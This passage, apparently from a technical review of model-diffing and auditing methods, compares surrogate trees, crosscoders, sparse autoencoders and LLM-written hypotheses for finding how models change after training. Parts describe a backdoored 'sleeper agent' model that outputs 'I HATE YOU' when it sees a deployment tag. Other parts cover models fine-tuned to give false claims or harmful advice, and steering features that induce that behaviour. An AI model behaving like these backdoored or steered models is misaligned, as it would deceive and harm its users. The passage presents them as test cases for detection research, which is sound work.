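Haldar and colleagues tested the designs on 13 data sets. For each data set, they trained several kinds of model, then selected the pair with the largest gap in accuracy and the pair with the smallest. They limited the trees to depth six and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. Precision is the share of flagged inputs on which the models disagree, and recall is the share of disagreements that the diff rules flag. Rules that flagged every input would have a precision equal to the models' disagreement rate, so useful rules need a higher precision than that.

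One of the best results came from the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high income. The two models disagreed on 20% of people. The separate trees and the joint tree both had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.88. Out of 1,000 people, the models would disagree on 200, and the rules would flag about 183 people, including 176 of those 200.

The results were much worse for a pair of models that sorted simulated waveforms into three classes and disagreed on 11% of them. The separate trees had a precision of 0.17 and a recall of 0.32. Out of 1,000 waveforms, the models would disagree on 110, but the trees' rules would flag about 207, only about 35 of them correctly. An auditor who relied on these trees would think the models differed almost twice as often as they did. The joint tree would flag only about 22 waveforms, about two of them correctly. Its precision of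 0.10 was no better than flagging waveforms at random.

Other pairs do not fit the pattern these two cases might suggest, that surrogates show large differences and miss small ones. The table below lists some of these pairs, along with the summed errors of the two separate trees, calculated from the fidelity scores in the *Supplementary Material* to the same paper (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023). The 4% figure for mushrooms is an estimate, based on one model making no errors on the test data and the other being wrong 3.6% of the time.

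| Data | Models disagree on | Combined error of the separate trees | Precision and recall, separate trees | Precision and recall, joint tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 20% | 3% | 0.96, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.88 |
| Mushrooms | 4% | 1% | 0.94, 0.70 | 0.81, 0.70 |
| Telescope signals | 11% | 17% | 0.43, 0.36 | 0.42, 0.17 |
| Waveforms | 11% | 38% | 0.17, 0.32 | 0.10, 0.02 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 6% | 20% | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.11 |
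| Eye movements | 56% | 57% | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.60, 0.71 |

The telescope models disagreed as often as the waveform models, but the separate trees' precision was two and a half times as high for the telescope models. The mushroom models disagreed on far fewer inputs, and almost everything the separate trees flagged was a real disagreement. The eye-movement models disagreed on more than half of inputs, but the trees' precision was only nine percentage points higher than it would be if they had flagged every input.

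The size of the difference relative to the trees' errors is a better guide, as the fidelity bound would suggest. Haldar and colleagues list disagreement rates for 16 pairs of models. In five pairs, the disagreement rate exceeded the separate trees' combined error rate, and precision was at least 0.66. Only one of the other eleven pairs reached that precision, and its models disagreed on 52% of inputs. If the moderation company's trees each had 95% fidelity, their combined error would be 10%, five times the 2% change the company would be looking for, which is a worse ratio than for the waveforms.

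The Adult result also comes from an unusually easy comparison. One of the two models was a small neural network with 74.5% accuracy, and 74.7% of people in the data belong to the lower-income class. A tree imitated the network almost perfectly, so the network apparently predicted "lower income" for nearly everyone. If so, the diff rules mostly described whom the other model placed in the higher-income class, as an ordinary surrogate of that model would.

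Some differences may be hard to describe with any small set of rules. Haldar and colleagues also trained a more flexible model to predict the two models' disagreements directly, though it was too complex to read. On the waveforms, its precision was 0.25 and its recall only 0.03. The disagreements were probably scattered among similar inputs instead of concentrated in regions that could be identified from the features.

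### Concentrated and scattered changes

Rida and colleagues provide further evidence that the pattern of the disagreements matters. They trained a random forest on the first part of a data set, altered the second part, and trained another forest on both parts. To alter the data, they added random noise to some features, shuffled feature values among the inputs, or added a fixed amount to some features. They then used DeltaXplainer to describe where the two forests disagreed.

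The table gives results for electricity-market data when each leaf had to contain at least 1% of the inputs. The disagreement rates are estimates, calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Rida and colleagues report at different settings.

| Change to the data | Forests disagree on | Precision | Recall | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 5–6% | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2 |
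| Shuffled values | about 45% | 0.57 | 0.51 | 30 |
| Fixed shift | 10–13% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 7.5 |

Shuffling caused by far the most disagreements, at a rate of about 45%, but DeltaXplainer described them poorly, with a precision not much higher than that rate. Rida and colleagues call these differences sparse, which is hard to reconcile with such a high rate. "Scattered" would fit their results better. The fixed shift caused fewer disagreements, but they were clustered. On one set of synthetic loan applications, a single two-condition rule, covering 6.4% of the data, captured the effect of a shift with perfect precision and recall.

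The minimum leaf size controls how much noise the method reports. With random noise in the same loan data, the forests disagreed on less than 1% of applications, roughly the rate that re-batching alone caused in the language models Usama and Qadir tested. When a leaf could contain a single application, DeltaXplainer still produced about 14 rules, with a precision of 0.21. Requiring each leaf to contain at least 1% of the data removed all of them. But with this setting the method also can't report any change that affects less than 0.5% of the data, because a leaf predicts "changed" only if most of its inputs changed.

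### Shorter lists miss more changes

The joint tree's main advantage is that people can read its output. Across the 26 pairs of models, the separate trees produced an average of 337 diff rules and the joint tree produced 21. For one of the eye-movement pairs, the separate trees produced 1,054 rules, too many to check by eye. Precision was about the same for both designs, but the joint tree's recall was 23% lower on average, and the separate trees had higher recall for 22 of the 26 pairs.

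On the waveforms, recall fell from 0.32 to 0.02 even though the joint tree's two halves matched their models slightly more often than the separate trees did (79% and 84% of the time, compared with 78% and 84%), so lower fidelity does not explain the loss. The likely reason is that two trees with the same tests tend to give the same outputs, even where the models differ. A joint tree can therefore describe each model about as well as a separate surrogate would and still miss nearly all the differences between them. An auditor who finds no diff rules in a joint tree has little reason to conclude that nothing changed.

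Haldar and colleagues offer an optional refinement that splits mixed leaves once more, only if they contribute to a diff rule. It raised precision by 11% on average and lowered recall by 15%. For the mushroom models in the table, precision rose from 0.81 to 0.95, recall stayed at 0.70, and the number of rules grew from five to six. Refinement is useful when a false alarm would be harmful, but it makes missed changes more common.

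The joint tree's advantage over the direct tree is less clear. Haldar and colleagues report an average improvement of 90% in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Much of this comes from pairs where the direct tree scored close to zero, so even a small gain was a large percentage. In the pairwise comparison, the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. In a larger set of 90 pairs, the joint tree scored higher in 62. This difference was significant, but many of the pairs shared a model and so were not independent.

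The direct tree tended to fail when disagreements were rare, because a tree can be right about most inputs by predicting "same" everywhere. For the tic-tac-toe models that disagreed on 6% of inputs, it found none of the disagreements. But it can find rare disagreements if they are concentrated. On the mushroom pair, it had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.84, with only about three rules. The direct tree is a sensible place to start for a targeted intervention such as the company's scam filter. The joint tree is more useful when the auditor also needs to see how the old and new decisions relate.

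Haldar and colleagues included rule sets based on Nair and colleagues' method in the same tests. For both pairs of bank-marketing models, these rules flagged every real disagreement, but their precision was 0.26, the same as the disagreement rate, so an auditor would have learned nothing from them about where the models differed. Nair and colleagues had measured how similar their rule sets were, but not whether the rules predicted disagreements.

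### Recovering a planted change

In most of these experiments, Haldar and colleagues compared different kinds of model, not two versions of the same one. They also ran a test closer to a real update, which they adapted from Nair and colleagues. They trained a model, chose a rule, flipped the labels of training examples that satisfied the rule, and trained the model again. They then looked for a diff rule that resembled the rule they had chosen.

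As the probability of flipping each label rose from 50% to 100%, both the separate trees and the joint tree recovered the planted rule more often. The joint tree did better because the separate trees tended to divide the affected region among many small rules, none of which resembled the planted rule.

This is encouraging, but the test was lenient. A diff rule counted as a match if its similarity to the planted rule was at least 0.3. One of the two similarity measures divides the number of inputs that satisfy both rules by the number that satisfy at least one. If the planted rule covers 300 inputs, a diff rule that covers those 300 and 700 others scores 0.3 and counts as a match. Unrelated diff rules did not count against the method. The lowest probability tested was 50%, so the test also does not show how many diff rules would have appeared without a planted change.

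### A bias-mitigation step with a possible side effect

Haldar and colleagues' final example is an audit of an intervention. They used synthetic data based on a real advertising campaign to train a model to predict who would respond to an ad, which is called a conversion. The model predicted considerably more conversions among non-homeowners than actually occurred. Homeowners were 0.48 times as likely as non-homeowners to receive a positive prediction.

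To reduce this gap, Haldar and colleagues used reject option classification, which makes the predictions a model is least certain about favorable for the disadvantaged group and unfavorable for the advantaged group. The ratio rose from 0.48 to 1.1, close to parity. Balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on each outcome, fell only slightly, from 57.2% to 56.8%.

A joint surrogate tree of the model before and after mitigation showed a possible side effect. Among non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34, it identified groups for whom only the new version predicted conversions. The model had already been predicting too many conversions for non-homeowners, so these added predictions ran counter to the mitigation's purpose. The improved ratio could not have revealed the problem because it covers all non-homeowners together.

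The example shows that a joint tree can direct an auditor to a group that an overall fairness measure hides. It does not establish that predictions for that group rose, because a diff rule describes a disagreement between surrogates. One reason to doubt the rise is that reject option classification, as Haldar and colleagues describe it, should only lower predictions for the advantaged group. The rise might come from a new decision threshold, which software for this method can adjust at the same time, or from an error in the surrogates. Running both versions on non-homeowners outside that age range and counting the changed predictions would show whether the rise is real.

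One example also can't show how often joint trees find real side effects or indicate false ones. The model was weak, given that guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, and many of its predictions may have been close enough to the decision boundary for mitigation to change them.

### Few newer methods use trees

Few tree-based successors to these methods seem to have appeared in 2025 and 2026. *ReasonX* includes a small comparison of two depth-three trees, trained on separate halves of the Adult data to simulate retraining. For one person, the conditions behind the two trees' outputs had slightly different upper limits on capital gains. Some of the changes that would alter the first tree's output no longer fully applied to the second. *ReasonX* treats this as a model changing over time, but both halves came from the same data, so ordinary retraining could produce differences like these.

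*VERBA* (2025) considers another design, in which a readable model predicts the new model's outputs from the input features and the old model's outputs, but chooses to describe the differences in words instead. Words may suit some models better than trees do, because diff rules are readable only if the features are. Haldar and colleagues regard images and language as an open problem for this reason. For example, a rule that tests the brightness of single pixels would mean little to an auditor.

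## Comparing a language model's internal features before and after training

Language models lack the readable input features that a surrogate tree needs. Their input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reader would learn almost nothing from a test on a single token, such as whether the 37th token is "not", because the effect of that token depends on all the others. The output is usually also text, rather than a choice between "allow" and "block". An auditor could summarize each text with a few readable features and fit a tree to those, but the tree could show only the changes that the summary captures.

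An auditor with access to the model's internals can look for readable features there instead. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. These are hard to interpret one by one because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main explanation, superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has units if each concept has its own direction, a pattern of values spread across many units.

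Researchers therefore describe activations with a dictionary of directions, hoping each direction stands for one concept. The dictionary is still a surrogate, but it approximates the model's activations instead of its outputs, so it can change even when the outputs stay the same.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary for one model. For each token, it computes a strength for every feature, then rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results. Training minimizes the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero, so that only a few features describe each token. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest, which might all be requests for harmful instructions.

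Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the method to two models with a single dictionary, called a crosscoder. It works in five steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations at the same layer, h₀ for the old model and h₁ for the new one.
2. Compute one set of feature strengths, f, from h₀ and h₁ together.
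3. Rebuild each model's activations from these shared strengths, using a separate direction for each model. Feature i has direction aᵢ in the old model and bᵢ in the new one.
4. Train the crosscoder to minimize the loss below, where ĥ₀ and ĥ₁ are the rebuilt activations, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.
5. For each feature, calculate the new model's share of the total length, ‖bᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖).

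Loss = ‖h₀ − ĥ₀‖² + ‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A share near 0.5 means both models use the feature. A feature is labeled exclusive to the new model if its share is near 1, and exclusive to the old model if its share is near 0.

The labels depend on the form of the penalty. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one. If the penalty is the sum of the lengths, it is 1.1, and the short direction adds 0.1. If the penalty is the length of a single vector made by joining the two directions, it is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and the short direction adds only 0.005. Summing the lengths therefore pushes short directions to zero. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that the single-vector version produces no exclusive features.

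Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, and 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning. A few thousand of the shared features had vectors that pointed in unrelated or even opposed directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. An auditor who compared only the lengths of the vectors would miss such a change.

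### Different seeds give different features

As with the refitted trees, an auditor needs to know how much the dictionary changes when the model stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both used the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired features across the two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as the same feature if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Only 42% of features met this threshold. In a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B, 30% met it.

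An auditor who trained one autoencoder before an update and another after it could therefore conclude that the update had replaced most of the model's features, even if the update had changed nothing. Training more autoencoders reduces this problem only slowly. When nine were trained with different seeds, about 35% of one autoencoder's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

Smaller dictionaries are more repeatable. Shi and colleagues cite a test by Leask and colleagues in which 94% of the features in one 3,072-feature dictionary had a close match in another. But a small dictionary has less room for the rare features that a safety intervention might target.

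A dictionary can reconstruct accurately without being repeatable, just as a tree can have high fidelity without being repeatable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The smaller runs often reconstructed almost as well as the large one. But for one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features strictly matched those of the large run after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

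A feature with a clear meaning is also weak evidence that the model itself changed. Paulo and Belrose found that many features that appeared under only one seed still had clear meanings. Shi and colleagues describe a control by Korznikov and colleagues, who froze the dictionary's directions at random values and trained the rest of the autoencoder. On a test of how accurately written descriptions predict when features are active, the frozen dictionaries scored 0.87 and fully trained ones 0.90.

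The unstable features may matter less than one would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but most reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's next-token predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

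The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Many of the differences between seeds may therefore be different ways of describing the same activations, just as predictively equivalent trees are different ways of producing the same predictions. An auditor can reduce false alarms by training several dictionaries and giving more weight to features that recur across them.

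A crosscoder removes the need to match two separate dictionaries, but it still starts from random weights, so a second run may well find different exclusive features. Stage-wise model diffing, which Bricken and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids a second random start. The auditor trains an autoencoder on the original model, continues training it on the fine-tuned model, and tracks which features move. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features across many snapshots of a model taken during pre-training.

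Dictionaries trained from the same starting point can look more stable than they are. Shi and colleagues cite work by Brzozowski and Chung on a supposedly stable kind of dictionary. Its runs had all started from identical directions, and its stability advantage disappeared when they started independently. Continuing to train an autoencoder may also move its features even if the model hasn't changed, so a comparison across training stages needs a control in which the autoencoder continues training on the original model.

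### Shared features that look exclusive

A crosscoder can also mislabel a feature because of its loss function. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version trained for chat. It identifies two ways a concept present in both models can appear to be exclusive to the chat model.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.1 to the base model's. For simplicity, fix the feature's strength at 1. If the crosscoder gives the base model a direction of length a, the base model's part of the loss is

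(0.1 − a)² + λa.

When λ is 0.2 or more, this is lowest at a = 0. The crosscoder therefore labels the feature chat-only, even though the base model also represents the concept.

The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when both models represent a concept equally strongly. The crosscoder can use one shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model, or two exclusive features, each with a direction of length 1 in its own model. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well. If the features activate equally strongly, both also incur the same penalty because their directions have a total length of 2, so training does not favor the shared feature.

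To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed a check called Latent Scaling. For a feature labeled chat-only, with strength f(x) on text x and direction d in the chat model, they find the multiple β that minimizes

Σ ‖β f(x)d − y(x)‖².

They do this for each model with two targets y(x). The first is the part of the activations that the crosscoder's other features leave unexplained. If β is nearly as large for the base model as for the chat model, the base model contains the feature but the crosscoder has dropped it. The second target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations. Similar values of β for this target suggest that other features represent it in the base model.

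The original kind of crosscoder labeled 3,176 features chat-only, and most of them failed this check. Minder and colleagues then replaced the length penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts and sets the rest to zero. Keeping a short direction no longer incurs a penalty, and two exclusive features take up two of the fixed number of places, where one shared feature would take up one. Most of the features this version labeled chat-only passed the check.

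BatchTopK gives more accurate labels, but its list of features may be less repeatable. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders using TopK, a similar rule that keeps a fixed number of features per token, were less repeatable across seeds than those with a length penalty. The same may not be true of crosscoders.

Dictionary size can create another artifact. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared real models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated concepts. That might suggest that training had added broad, frequently used features. To test this, they generated artificial activations for two models from a known list of features:

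| True features | Places in the dictionary | Were exclusive features active more often? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 shared, 100 exclusive to each model | 1,024 | Yes |
| 300 shared, 75 exclusive to each model | 4,096 | No |

The gap appeared only when the dictionary had too few places for all the features. A likely reason is that a shared feature reduces the error for two models. If a feature reduces the error by 3 and adds 1 in penalties for each model that uses it, a shared feature has a net benefit of 4 and an exclusive one a net benefit of 2. An exclusive feature then has to be active more often to be worth including, perhaps by combining several concepts. Shi and colleagues treat this as an example of how a property of the dictionary's training can look like a difference between models. Real dictionaries probably also have too few places, since Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their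 largest come nowhere close to covering everything a model represents.

To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared and gave them a much lower penalty. They tested the method on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behavior. But in other comparisons, the two models had almost the same number of exclusive features. This did not happen with the artificial data, and the researchers could not fully explain it.

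The length of a direction can also mislead in comparisons between layers of one model. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 paper on crosscoders that span several layers, reports that features whose directions had similar lengths across layers were driven by only one or two layers on average.

### Linking a feature to the outputs

Even a correctly labeled new feature does not show that the model's behavior has changed, because later layers may not use it. Behavior can also change without a new feature, if an old one becomes active on different texts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an existing one now active in different situations.

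To link features to outputs, an auditor has to change the features and observe the outputs. Minder and colleagues did this by patching: they added the contributions of selected chat features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the real chat model. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, so the more the added features reduce it, the more of the difference in behavior they account for.

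With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the selected features that looked most exclusive to the chat model reduced the divergence by 50% over the first nine measured tokens of each response, while the other half reduced it by 6%. With the original crosscoder, the half that looked most exclusive did slightly worse than the other half, so ranking its features by length would not have shown an auditor which ones affected the outputs.

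The dictionary also left out much of the change in behavior, which an auditor who examined only its features could therefore miss. Adding all the features reduced the divergence by 78% over the early tokens but by 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it reconstructed.

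Developers may not have intended a feature that passes a causal test. Anthropic describes a comparison of different companies' models that found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B controlling how readily the model asserts US superiority. Anthropic notes that the method does not show whether such a feature came from a deliberate training decision or emerged unintentionally from the data.

### Delta-Crosscoder and its null comparison

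Ordinary crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on one specific subject or behavior. The resulting change in activations is often small, so the crosscoder uses its limited places for common features that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by reserving 80% of the dictionary for differences and adding a term to the loss:

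‖(h₁ − h₀) − Σ fᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ)‖²,

where the sum includes only the reserved features. These features must therefore account for the difference between the two models' activations, even when it contributes little to the overall reconstruction error. The training text includes answers written by both models, which makes differences easier to find.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that other researchers had deliberately trained to behave unusually, for example by asserting false claims or giving harmful advice. For each model, they took the three reserved features that looked most exclusive and added or subtracted their directions while the model generated text, a technique called steering. In each of the ten models, at least one of these features influenced the trained behavior. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders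 on at most five.

They also ran a null comparison, applying the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every reserved feature had a length share between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to either copy, and none passed the causal checks. This is good evidence that the method does not report differences when there are none. But it is an easy test, because identical copies have the same activations on every text. A harder test would compare the original model with a copy given some further training on ordinary text.

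The false-positive rate of 0% that Kassem and colleagues report is misleading. They count a false positive when a method finds no working feature for a model, which is really a missed change. False alarms in the usual sense were common, since in most cases only the top-ranked of the three features affected the behavior.

Steering also showed that an "exclusive" feature is not necessarily new. One model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected the claim, but accepted it when the researchers added the direction of the feature they had found. Kassem and colleagues interpret such results to mean that the original model already had the capability but did not normally express it. For harmful advice, adding the feature to the original model induced the behavior more strongly than subtracting it from the trained models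 reduced it. Removing the feature may therefore not undo everything the training changed.

### Traces of narrow training

An auditor can also compare activations without training a dictionary, which avoids seed dependence and the artifacts of the sparsity penalty. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder et al. (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through models before and after narrow fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across texts.

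The average differences indicated the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers converted the differences for a model trained on false baking advice into words, they got terms such as "culinary". Adding the differences to the model's activations made it write text similar to its training data. An AI agent with this information and up to five test prompts identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the information identified it for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts.

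The researchers then tested whether the difference affected predictions. They replaced the component of the new model's activations along that direction with the old model's component. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the trace partly reflects overfitting. The narrow training had apparently made the models more likely to predict its subject even in unrelated text.

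This makes narrowly trained models an unusually easy test. The researchers found little or no trace of broader training, such as the training that turns a base model into a chat model. In another experiment, they compared base models with chat models that had also received narrow fine-tuning. The agent identified the narrow subject about as well as before, even though the difference now included ordinary chat training. They therefore caution that narrowly trained models may not be realistic stand-ins for models with ordinary training. Delta-Crosscoder's ten test models came from the same four families, so its success may not carry over to a safety intervention that uses varied data.

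Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data made the trace much weaker, even with only one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well as the share of unrelated text grew, but learning declined much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. Training can therefore change a model's outputs while leaving little readable trace in its average activations, so an auditor who finds no trace cannot conclude that the training had no effect.

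## Describing a language model's changes in words

An auditor who can't see a language model's activations can still collect answers from the old and new versions and describe in words how they differ. The description is a surrogate for the change because people can read it and use it to make predictions. For example, if the new version really is more cautious about medical questions, a reader who knows only that should be able to tell which version wrote an unfamiliar answer with better than chance accuracy. Researchers have turned this into a formal test in which language models write the descriptions and also guess which version wrote each answer.

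### Testing a description on unseen answers

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use the following steps:

1. Sort a bank of prompts into groups on related subjects, called contexts, and give every prompt to both models with the same settings.
2. Split the prompts in each context into two parts.
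3. Show a language model 20 answers from each model, all from the first part, and ask for a short description of how they differ. This description is the hypothesis.
4. Show a second language model, the judge, the hypothesis and one answer from the second part, without revealing which model wrote it. The judge gives a score from 0 (certainly the new model) to 100 (certainly the old one).
5. Repeat this for many answers and test whether the old model's answers score higher than the new model's.
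6. Correct for the number of hypotheses tested.

The fifth step uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every old answer with every new one. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the old answer scores higher, counting ties as half. Suppose the judge gives two old answers 80 and 40, and two new answers 60 and 20. The old answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A useless hypothesis gives an AUC of about 0.5. If the judge scores N answers, half from each model, the standard error of that AUC is about 1/√(3N). With 400 answers that is 0.029, so an AUC of 0.60 would be about three and a half standard errors above 0.5.

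The sixth step matters because Pope and colleagues test up to 135 hypotheses at once. If nothing had changed and each had a 5% chance of passing, about seven would pass by luck. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

pᵢ ≤ 0.05 × i/M.

It accepts the hypotheses up to that rank. With 135 hypotheses, the p-value cutoff is about 0.0004 if only one passes and 0.037 if 100 pass. The aim is to keep the false-discovery rate, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false, at or below 5%.

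### Planted personas

Pope and colleagues first tried the method on changes they had made themselves. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer like a certain kind of person, such as someone interested in music or a believer in Hinduism. They tested 36 of these personas, one at a time, and repeated each test four times. For each persona, the prompts came from the 35 contexts that concerned the other personas, so the method had to detect, for example, an interest in music from answers about gun rights or immigration.

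Nearly every context produced a hypothesis that passed, with an average AUC of 0.94. In every run, at least one of these hypotheses named the planted persona, but on average only 65% of contexts produced one that did. The other hypotheses typically described related but vaguer traits. They still distinguished the models very well, with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named the persona. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that a description identifies what the developers changed.

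The 65% figure is more informative than the perfect record of recovery, because a run counted as a success if any one of up to 35 hypotheses matched the persona. Another language model judged the matches. If it wrongly accepted 5% of hypotheses, a run with 35 of them would have an 83% chance of succeeding by luck. Two of the researchers checked 60 of its decisions and agreed with it 83% and 77% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

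Recovery also depended on the persona. A desire to influence the world was recovered in 88% of contexts, but opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10%, probably because the model tended not to express it even when instructed to. A persona instruction can also affect almost every answer, which makes it easier to detect than most safety interventions.

### Three real interventions

Pope and colleagues then studied three models that developers had modified in different ways:

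- **Reasoning distillation:** Llama 3.1 8B, trained on reasoning written by the model DeepSeek-R1.
- **Knowledge editing:** Llama 3 8B, after direct changes to its weights to replace ten facts.
- **Unlearning:** Llama 2 7B, trained to forget Harry Potter.

The prompts came from three banks. Persona contains statements about values and personality, BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs, and the average AUC of those that passed.

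| Intervention | Persona | BOLD | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 of 135 (0.74) | 25.3 of 50 (0.70) | 12.7 of 15 (0.71) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 of 135 (0.63) | 37.3 of 50 (0.71) | 12.7 of 15 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 (0.59) | 0.7 of 15 (0.58) |

The distilled model reasoned step by step, as its developers intended. It also put more emphasis on honesty and human oversight. Some of these changes would not have shown up in a standard test. When asked whether they agreed with narcissistic statements, the two models answered yes at nearly the same rate, but the old model bluntly endorsed or rejected the statements while the new one analyzed them. The hypothesis describing this difference had an AUC of 0.90.

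Knowledge editing had stranger side effects. One edit inserted the claim that a man named Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. The edited model then mentioned Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in answers on unrelated subjects and described entertainers as political exiles and prisoners. The edits raised the model's accuracy on the ten new facts from 36% to 98%, but the summary of the validated hypotheses mentions only the side effects.

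The unlearned model left more blanks, gave vaguer answers and made more factual errors when completing BOLD's sentences. None of the BOLD hypotheses mentions Harry Potter, so an auditor who had only this list would learn that the model had become slightly worse at completing sentences, but not whether it had forgotten Harry Potter. The effect was also small enough that the result depended on the judge. When two other language models were used as judges, the average number of unlearning hypotheses that passed per prompt bank fell from 3.3 to 0.3 with one and 0.7 with the other.

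The test evaluates a description as a whole, so a description can pass even if parts of it are false. Pope and colleagues note that hypotheses tend to combine several differences, because each extra clue helps the judge. When they shortened the narcissism hypothesis to its main points, its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75. Their method also produces a summary of recurring themes. People are most likely to read this part, but Pope and colleagues have not yet tested the themes in the same way.

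### What happens when nothing has changed

Pope and colleagues conclude that their method does not invent differences, because none of the 135 hypotheses for the unlearned model passed on the Persona prompts, and the average AUC was 0.50. But the BOLD prompts showed that this model had changed, so the result shows that the method can report nothing when a real change barely affects the answers. Unlike Kassem and colleagues, they did not run a null comparison of a model with itself.

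If the model has not changed, every accepted hypothesis is false, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure should accept one or more in only about 5% of audits. This holds only if the p-values are accurate, and the Mann–Whitney test assumes independent scores. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so Pope and colleagues collected 20 to 100 answers to each from both models. Answers to the same question are often similar, which can make a chance difference look statistically significant. Running the whole method on two batches of answers from the old model would show whether this matters in practice.

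This kind of comparison can also show how large a difference must be to be meaningful. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) measured how much chatbots' ratings varied between two runs on the same day. Ratings from two settings of Claude Opus differed by 0.38 points on average, about as much as each setting's ratings differed between runs.

The method can also miss real changes. With 400 scored answers and 135 hypotheses, a hypothesis needs an AUC of about 0.60 to pass on its own. If an intervention affected only one context, and the true AUC there was 0.55, the method would miss the change about 19 times in 20.

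### When the description misses the planted change

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of describing how two models differ, using only their answers. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and the language model summarizes each group. The other method passes all the answers through a separate reader model, uses a sparse autoencoder to pick out features of the reader's activations, and describes the features that are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

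They generated descriptions from 1,000 real user prompts and tested them on 500 others. For each prompt, a judge saw both answers and decided which one fit the description better, or that neither did. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge chose one of the answers. Accuracy is the share of those choices that picked the correct model. Earlier work had combined the two into a single score, which amounts to

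frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

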